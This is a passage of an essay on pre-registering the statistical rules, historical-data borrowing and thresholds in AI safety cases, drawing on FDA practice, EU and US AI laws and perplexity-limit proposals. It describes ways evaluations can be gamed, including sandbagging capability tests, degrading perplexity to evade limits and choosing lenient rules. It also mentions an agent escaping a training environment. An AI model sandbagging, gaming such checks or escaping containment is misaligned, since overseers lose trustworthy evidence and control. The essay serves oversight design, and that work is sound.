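This is good advice for analysts who want the best estimate from data they trust. It is less reassuring to outsiders who suspect that a developer picked a model to make its results look good, and who want to know what happens if that model is wrong. The proposed fix also needs a prior on how far apart the rates might be, which the developer would also choose. Calderazzo and colleagues present their caps partly as protection against this kind of uncertainty.

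### Viele's reply

In November 2026, Kert Viele, a statistician at the clinical trial design firm Berry Consultants, responded to the work on power with *Can Borrowing Historical Data Ever Increase Power?* Viele accepts that borrowing can't raise power under the standard form of type I error control, but questions what that form controls. Viele argues that borrowing on the control arm can be the better choice if the aim is to reach fewer false positive conclusions.

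The argument begins with an analogy in which a surgeon has to choose an operation for patients of two subtypes but can't tell which subtype a patient belongs to. Operation A has a death rate of 2.5% in both subtypes. Operation C has a death rate of 1.0% in the first subtype and 2.6% in the second, and operation D has 0.5% and 4.0%. A rule capping the death rate at 2.5% in each subtype would reject C and D. Yet C causes fewer deaths than A if more than about 6% of patients belong to the first subtype, and D causes fewer than A if that share is more than about 43%.

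A trial without borrowing resembles operation A, because its error rate is the same however well the old controls match. A trial with borrowing resembles C or D, because it has fewer errors when the match is good and more when it is bad. Strict control of type I error depends only on the worst case, however unlikely that case is.

One way to apply this idea is to ask what share of positive conclusions are false. A European Medicines Agency study report on borrowing methods (EMA, 2025) includes a related measure, the probability, before a trial begins, that it will give a false positive result. These measures are closer to what the public cares about than an error rate calculated for one fixed value of the truth.

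Viele limits the argument to control groups, and that limit matters for the safeguard test. Suppose 90% of the safeguards that developers test fail 1% of the time and the other 10% fail 5% of the time. Without borrowing, 0.9% of passes are false. The share rises to 2.4% with a starting weight of 0.5 and to 6.7% with the best-fit weight. Borrowing also lets more good safeguards pass, which a developer might think worth the extra false passes, but it doesn't make a pass more trustworthy.

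The share also depends on an assumption about how many safeguards are bad. If half of them fail 5% of the time, 39% of passes under the best-fit rule are false. A developer that reports this measure could therefore improve it by assuming that fewer of its safeguards are bad.

Evidence from many earlier comparisons would help. In another post, Viele suggests collecting many trials to learn how closely outside data usually agree with new data, and then designing the borrowing to match. AI developers could do the same by publishing how well each model's safeguard record predicted the next model's. A company with only three or four generations of comparable tests would still have little evidence, but several companies could pool their comparisons.

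### Where the discretion goes

Even when a formula computes the weight, the developer still chooses the kind of rule, its settings, the measure of similarity and the pool of sources. In the invented example, each of these choices can reverse the verdict on the same 3 failures in 60. Under all the rules below, the final weight depends on the new data.

| Rule | Probability that the rate is below 5% | Pass? | False passes at a true rate of 5% |
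|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a starting weight of 0.5 | 0.77 | No | 19% |
| Best-fit weight | 0.997 | Yes | 65% |
| Best-fit weight, narrower vague prior | 0.56 | No | 19% |
| Pool if Fisher's exact test finds no difference | 0.997 | Yes | 65% |
| Pool if a chi-square test finds no difference | 0.36 | No | 42% |
| Best-fit weight, riskier earlier model | 0.53 | No | 0% |

#### The rule

The first two rows differ only in the kind of rule. Weru and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how to choose a borrowing method or its settings, so statisticians can't settle the matter by pointing to a standard method, and a developer could cite respectable papers for either row.

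#### The settings

The third row replaces the flat prior with Beta(1, 19), which acts like 1 failure in 20 attempts. This prior fits 3 failures in 60 much better than the flat prior does, so the best-fit rule gives the old record no weight, and the safeguard fails.

Registering the starting weight is therefore not enough. *On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* shows that many different pairs of weight and width give practically the same results. If the vague part is already a very wide normal prior, making it ten times wider multiplies the odds in favour of the old record by about ten, so a registered weight of 0.5 has the effect of a weight of 0.91. In the paper's most extreme case, the vague part was so wide that the analysis kept borrowing fully from the old data however badly the new data disagreed with it.

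Weru and colleagues found that the centre and shape of the vague part also matter. In a trial with no control group, a vague normal prior centred on the old average eventually pushed the type I error rate to 100% as the conflict grew. Centring it on the boundary between success and failure removed that upward trend.

A setting can also limit the total amount of borrowing. Mariani and colleagues simulated a tuberculosis trial with a setting for how much true rates vary between studies. At the second look, when the trial had data from 200 participants, the old studies counted as 1,391 extra participants if this setting was zero and 57 if it capped borrowing at the size of the current trial. The chance of having declared success by then was 99% in the first case, 41% in the second, and 23% without borrowing. Mariani and colleagues consider the first version excessive, but both versions computed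 the similarity of the old and new data in the same way.

#### The measure of similarity

The fourth and fifth rows use a method that Kopp-Schneider and colleagues call test-then-pool. The analyst first tests whether the old and new rates differ, then combines the data in full if the test finds no significant difference and ignores the old data otherwise. Most readers wouldn't notice which test a plan named, but the choice can change the result. For 2 failures in 200 and 3 in 60, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.08 and the ordinary chi-square test gives 0.048. With the usual cutoff of 0.05, the developer using Fisher's test pools the data and passes the safeguard, while the developer using the chi-square test doesn't pool and fails it.

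Similarity scores can also depend on study size, which readers may not expect. Mariani and colleagues say they chose their measure, the Hellinger distance, "mainly for convenience". It compares two whole distributions, so a difference in study size can lower the score even when the results are close. An old adult trial had 4 cases of active tuberculosis among 3,443 people, close to the rate assumed for the new trial. At the second look, it still scored lower than a trial with no cases among 358 children, because the adult trial was so much larger than the new one. There are reasons to limit the influence of a very large study, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the adults' results were a poor match.

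#### The pool of sources

In the last row, the developer borrows from the riskier earlier model, which had 10 failures in 200. That record predicts 3 failures in 60 about seven times as well as the safer record, so a rule that compared the two would favour the riskier one. But a best-fit rule that has only the safer record compares that record with the flat prior and gives it full weight. With the riskier record, the safeguard would fail even after 60 clean attempts.

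Adding unsuitable sources may do less harm than leaving out suitable ones if the rule detects disagreement well. Mariani and colleagues added two trials of different treatments to their pool, one of them in people with HIV, who had a much higher rate of tuberculosis. The HIV trial received a similarity score of zero, and the other trial scored 0.11 at the second look and 0.04 by the end. Total borrowing hardly changed.

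### What a rule fixed in advance removes

A developer that registers a complete rule, including all these choices, can't change the rule after seeing the new result. If it registered the mixture with a starting weight of 0.5, it has to accept the probability of 0.77 and fail the safeguard. If it registered only "a data-driven weight", it can still search the table above for a row that passes. That would be data dredging among formulas instead of weights, and the report would look more objective than one with a weight picked by hand.

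Registration doesn't stop the developer from choosing a lenient rule at the start. Suppose informal tests lead it to suspect that its safeguard fails 6% of the time, which is over the limit. The mixture would wrongly pass such a safeguard 12% of the time, while the best-fit rule would do so 51% of the time. The developer could register the best-fit rule for that reason and then follow it exactly.

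A data-driven weight can also increase the effect of other late choices. Suppose the new test gave 4 failures, and a reviewer then decided that one of them was harmless. With a fixed starting weight of 0.5, the probability would rise from 0.45 to 0.77 and the safeguard would still fail. Under the best-fit rule, the probability would rise from 0.19 to 0.997. The plan therefore has to fix the method for counting failures as carefully as it fixes the weight, for example by having graders judge the answers before anyone calculates a total.

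For a simple test like this one, a developer can make its rule much easier to judge by also publishing the results that would pass. "We will release the model after up to three failures in 60 attempts" means the same as the best-fit formula, and a reader who knows no Bayesian statistics can ask why a safeguard with an observed failure rate of 5% should pass a test for rates below 5%. More complicated tests have too many possible results to list, so the developer would instead have to publish simulated pass rates for safeguards with failure rates just over the limit.

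## Would the FDA's approach bind AI developers?

AI developers don't have to follow the FDA draft, because the agency regulates drugs and medical devices, not general-purpose AI models. There also seems to be no published attempt to apply the draft to AI safety cases. The closest proposals borrow other parts of drug regulation. Kaur compares today's AI safety testing with medicine before failures such as thalidomide led to large, pre-registered trials, and argues that adopting such standards would be cheaper before a disaster than after one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes requiring high-risk organisations to register their research plans with an authority, and cites the FDA's review of clinical trials as a precedent. The safety-case file described below is therefore a new and untested adaptation of the FDA's advice.

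### Why drug companies follow the advice

The FDA's guidance doesn't bind drug companies either, but they have strong reasons to follow it. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the company has to supply substantial evidence that the drug works. If the evidence doesn't convince the FDA, the agency refuses approval and lists the faults. The company then has to fix them, which may take another trial, or give up on the drug.

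FDA also sees the plan before there are any results. A company has to submit its first plans for testing a drug in people and wait 30 days, during which FDA can stop the trial. The company also has to submit the protocol of each later trial before starting it. FDA therefore usually knows which earlier trials exist, including any unfavourable ones that the company leaves out of its prior.

After the trial, the company submits data on individual patients so the FDA can repeat the analysis, as its statisticians did for belimumab. For analyses that rely on random sampling, the FDA also wants the code, the software version and the random number generator's seed, so that reviewers can get the same numbers.

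A company can also bind FDA through a special protocol assessment, a written agreement between the two on a trial's design and planned analysis. Once the trial has begun, FDA can depart from the agreement without the company's consent only if a substantial scientific issue comes to light. A developer that judges its own model has no other party to hold it to such an agreement.

### AI laws in Europe and the United States

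The European Union comes closest to the FDA's approach. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter has to write a framework with measurable tiers of risk and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, includes for each risk at least one tier that the developer's current models have not reached, so the developer has to describe the next threshold before a model reaches it. METR's example for cyberattacks is a model that succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

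The Code lets each developer choose its own tiers. METR says it doesn't believe its own template would reduce risks to acceptable levels. A developer has to reassess its framework at least once a year. It may loosen a tier, but it has to record how and why, and send the updated framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days. By the time it releases a model, it has to give the Office a report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The requirement to state those conditions resembles STREAM's question about which results would have changed the verdict, but a developer can write its answer after the tests.

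A developer doesn't need the AI Office's approval to release a model. But since August 2, 2026, the European Commission, which runs the Office, has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Still, the Commission has to find a problem before it can act, whereas a drug company has to convince FDA before it can sell its drug.

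California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly holds large developers to their own promises. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the developer violates its framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could loosen a threshold on the day it releases a model and explain why four weeks later.

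SB 53 could still give the FDA's list some legal force, because a developer that wrote the list into its framework would violate the law by ignoring it. But the penalty also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since nobody can prove that a company broke a promise to use sound judgement. Outside standards might help. According to METR's template, SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. If a standards body adopted rules on pre-specification, developers in California would have to say how they handle those rules.

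New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final agreement dropped that ban. Neither state can therefore refuse a release because its safety case is weak.

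*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes giving regulators a power much like the FDA's. They would eventually use independent tests to decide whether to authorise high-risk models, and could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if the evidence fell short. Speed would be a problem, because the FDA aims to review a standard new drug within ten months of accepting the application, while Anthropic released major models in both September and November 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests automating the early screening of research plans, but judging whether a prior was fair would be much harder to automate.

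### External review at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a full outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't meaningfully assess the conclusions. The chief executive, the board, the officer responsible for the policy and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious, so none of them can prevent a review alone. The Trust can also request a review when these conditions don't hold.

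It is unclear whether the first condition now holds. Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall progress and the models it expected to build, so it could argue that no existing model crosses the threshold. The Trust could settle the matter by requesting a review.

Reviewers would have good access. They would receive a report with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights, and they could publish criticism if they kept confidential details secret. They are not allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic selects them, with the Trust's approval, and sends them a finished report instead of a plan. The chief executive and the responsible officer make the final decision, and a reviewer who finds the argument inadequate can't stop a release.

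The policy also states that Anthropic can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

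| Regime | Plan before the test | Outside access to the evidence | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug review | Full protocol goes to FDA | FDA receives patient-level data | Yes, before any sale |
| EU AI Act and Code | Framework goes to the AI Office | Commission can demand documents and test the model | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| California's SB 53 | Public framework | No general right to raw test data | No, only fines |
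| New York's RAISE Act | Public framework | No general right to raw test data | No, only fines |
| Anthropic's policy | Public policy, without detailed tests | Reviewers, under some conditions | No |

### A safety-case file based on FDA's list

A developer could voluntarily adopt most of the FDA's documentation list. Before testing, it would deposit every entry below except the last, deviations, which it would add as they happened.

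| Entry | What the developer records | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and decision | The version under test, its safeguards, its intended users and the decision at stake | Compare the tested version with the released one |
| Earlier evaluations | Every relevant test of earlier models, with raw counts, including unfavourable results | Compare the list with logs of test runs |
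| Exclusions | Each result left out, and why | Put it back and repeat the calculation |
| Thresholds | The success criterion for each risk and each decision point | Read the dated plan |
| Weighting rule | The formula, settings, pool of sources and code | Run the code on invented results |
| Sensitivity range | The other priors and weights the developer will try | Try values outside the range |
| Deviations | Each change, with its date, its reason and the result without it | Compare the report with the plan |

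The first entry isn't on the FDA's list because drug applications already settle what the product is and what the agency has to decide, which AI safety cases often leave unclear. Barrett and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used its safety case to decide on releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether "the model" included tools and long-term memory. The case covered "internal deployment", but they didn't know whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's paper also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

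Barrett and colleagues also want a safety case to state how long it is valid and what behaviour would invalidate it. This matters more for AI than for drugs. DeepMind's argument relied on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are trying to build some of those abilities because they make a model more useful.

The FDA also asks sponsors to justify borrowing, including why they couldn't run a study without it. Many AI developers would struggle to explain this. A developer that can run another 500 automated attacks in an afternoon has little reason to rely on an old model's record. It would have a much better reason if the alternative were a laboratory trial that takes months and needs human volunteers.

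The deposit could be short for a simple test. For the invented safeguard test with 60 attempts, a developer might register a mixture prior with a starting weight of 0.5 and a rule that the safeguard passes if it fails at most once. The developer would also state that a safeguard with a true failure rate of 5% would pass 19% of the time, name the people who decide what counts as a failure, and promise to report results with no borrowing and with full borrowing. Software such as Penn's package could produce part of the deposit automatically.

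### What outsiders could verify

Outsiders can check the date of a plan even if its contents must stay secret, as they might for weapons-related tests. The developer publishes a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single character. A reviewer who later receives the file can recompute the hash and check that it matches. But a hash doesn't show how many other plans the developer deposited, so it would be safer for a third party, such as a government AI institute, to hold the plans and report how many it received.

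A dated plan doesn't prove that testing hadn't already begun. Outsiders need the developer's logs of test runs to check that, and to check the list of earlier evaluations. Drug companies also produce most of the evidence about their own products, but the FDA already knows about many of their trials. An AI developer can run an evaluation that nobody outside the company hears about.

Random checks could catch many omissions. Suppose a developer ran 40 relevant evaluations and left the 4 with the worst results out of its file. An auditor who picked 10 runs at random from a complete log and looked for them in the file would find at least one omission 70% of the time. Checking 20 runs would raise that to 95%. The log would have to come from the computing systems, because a developer that leaves results out of a file could also leave them out of a list it compiles itself.

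Auditors inside the company would be well placed to do this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. If they could also sample the logs, they could check the entry that outsiders currently find hardest to verify.

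Third parties can also keep a set of attacks secret and run them against the finished safeguards, since a developer can't tune its safeguards to attacks it has never seen. They would need new attacks regularly, because a developer that hosts the model can read the attacks they run.

Secret questions help much less in tests of dangerous capabilities, where a developer may prefer a low score and could get one by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Outsiders would therefore have to draw out those capabilities themselves, using a version without the usual refusals. METR's template provides for access to a model's most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards, and to its written reasoning.

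No audit can establish whether a developer sincerely believed its prior. If a developer registers a 50% chance that an old record applies, reviewers can see when it wrote the number down and how much the number matters, but they have to judge for themselves whether 50% is reasonable.

### Testing without a clear start

A drug trial's plan can be set before the first patient enrols, but AI developers test their models throughout training. European guidelines require them to assess systemic risks continuously from the start of the main training run. METR's template proposes light tests each time effective computing power doubles and after each later phase of training, with a full assessment before release. By the time of that full assessment, the developer already has a good idea of what the results will be.

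Even a careful researcher can have this problem. Gringras registered the second phase of the scaffolding study separately, but exploratory tests of 50 cases per condition had already informed its hypotheses. Gringras acknowledges that this makes that phase's results less of a genuine prediction.

Repeated testing also gives a weak safeguard several chances to pass. If a safeguard must block all 60 attacks in a test to pass, one that fails 5% of the time has a 4.6% chance of passing. If the developer tests five versions with small changes that don't improve it, the chance that at least one passes is 21%. The developer could bring that chance back below 5% by requiring each version to block 90 attacks. But a good safeguard, with a failure rate of 1%, would then pass any single test only 40% of the time instead of 55%.

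Drug trials that check the data early face the same problem, and the FDA asks sponsors to specify the success criterion for each check. An AI developer could write a similar plan before training starts, specifying how many versions it may test, which results count and how the criterion tightens with each attempt. Light tests during training could still guide development without counting towards the final verdict, though a bad result should always be able to stop a release.

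### Models that change after the test

Developers often retrain a model or adjust its safeguards after the main tests. FDA has already dealt with a similar problem for medical devices that use AI. Since 2022, US law has allowed it to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. According to guidance that FDA finalised in December 2024, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The company can make a change without a new application if the plan covers the change and the change meets the plan's acceptance criteria.

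For example, a company that sells software for spotting strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on scans from more hospitals. The plan could require the new version to miss no more strokes than the old one on a separate set of scans. If the new version fails this test, the company can't use the plan to release it.

An AI developer could write such a plan for a new safety filter, or for extra training that makes the model refuse fewer harmless requests. The plan might allow the update if at most one of 60 new attacks succeeds and scores on specified tests of dangerous capabilities don't rise. This would answer the objection that pre-specification prevents a product from changing, because the developer could still update the model under rules set in advance.

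The comparison works best for small updates. The FDA expects a device to keep its intended use, and reading brain scans is a much narrower use than those of a general-purpose model. A new generation of models, or an old model with powerful new tools, would need a new safety case. The device company also can't widen its plan without the FDA's agreement, while an AI developer that approves its own plan can add whatever change it wants to make next.

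Europe's rules contain a rough counterpart. In METR's template, a developer can skip some of the repeated assessments and outside testing for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" when compared with one already assessed. A developer could misuse this exemption by choosing the comparison after seeing the results, so it should name the reference model and the permitted differences beforehand.

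### Rare harms and disputed thresholds

Some of the worst harms from AI may be too rare to measure by counting failures. Suppose a model is unacceptable if it gives catastrophic help once in 100,000 prompts and acceptable at half that rate. Even 100,000 prompts without such a failure would lower the odds that it is unacceptable by a factor of only about 1.6. Kaur calculates that, at the same 2-to-1 ratio, that many failure-free prompts can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur thinks the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

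Skilled attackers can provide some evidence that a model is safe. Kaur imagines a campaign that breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Suppose instead that a fixed set of prompts produces a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts from an unsafe model, and half as often from a safe one. About 4,400 prompts in a row would have to produce no harmful response to lower the odds as much. But the campaign's percentages are invented, and a developer would have to justify its own, for example by running the campaign against models with known faults. The safety-case file should include that evidence. Otherwise a developer could claim after a failed attack that its testers almost always break unsafe models.

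For rare harms, the file should also state the most a clean result could change the odds, which anyone can calculate from the assumed rates before the test.

Developers also disagree about where to set the thresholds. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) accepts that thresholds depend on the context, but still recommends that developers fix them before they see outcomes. That would make them state openly how many safe releases they are willing to block to prevent a dangerous one. Fixing thresholds in advance is the right response to the disagreement, because if experts would accept anything from 1% to 5%, a developer that chooses afterwards can pick any number in that range and still defend it.

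Thresholds written into law have to be easier to change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that regulators like measures such as revenue, spending and computing power because they are simple and predictable, but it cites the computing power used for initial training as an example of how such a measure can go wrong. It says any legal threshold that triggers an audit should be open to revision. Drug regulators also change how much risk they accept, but a company seeking approval can't make that decision itself.

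### Agreed limits between developers

On November 30, 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Under their proposal, a single company would no longer decide some thresholds alone. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

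Altman and Brockman argue in a post that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind. In September, after an agent escaped from a restricted training environment, OpenAI paused work on its strongest models, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. A company couldn't simply move an agreed limit after seeing its own model's score. But Altman and Brockman don't say in the post where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

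OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated as

perplexity = *e*ᴸ,

where *L* is the average loss, a measure of how improbable the model considered each actual word or word fragment. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is about as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely options. Lower values are better, so a limit would stop developers from training models with a perplexity below a certain number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested combining perplexity with other measurements and keeping each limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

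Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. It is also easy to game. Finally, a limit on loss would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which the limit wouldn't restrict.

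*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates the gaming problem with a model that never uses the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, yet it would predict ordinary text badly wherever that letter appeared. Suppose a developer makes a model with a perplexity of 4 much worse at predicting 1% of word fragments, adding 10 to the loss on each. The average loss rises by 0.1 and the perplexity rises to about 4.4, although the model may be just as useful for most work. Keeping the test text secret wouldn't prevent this, because the developer wants a worse score.

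Larsen and colleagues still think perplexity is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, because it is a concrete number. They support a perplexity limit as part of a larger agreement, but prefer other ways of slowing development.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* provides some evidence on how much progress a limit on perplexity would leave uncontrolled. It studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general capability rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, especially if a limit made companies concentrate on other ways of improving their models.

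To use the proposal as a success criterion, developers would have to agree on the test text, the stage of training at which to measure a model, the limit itself, and what safeguards would be enough to exceed it. Each company would presumably argue that its safeguards were enough in a safety case, and it could still choose its priors and weights after seeing the results unless the agreement also covered them.
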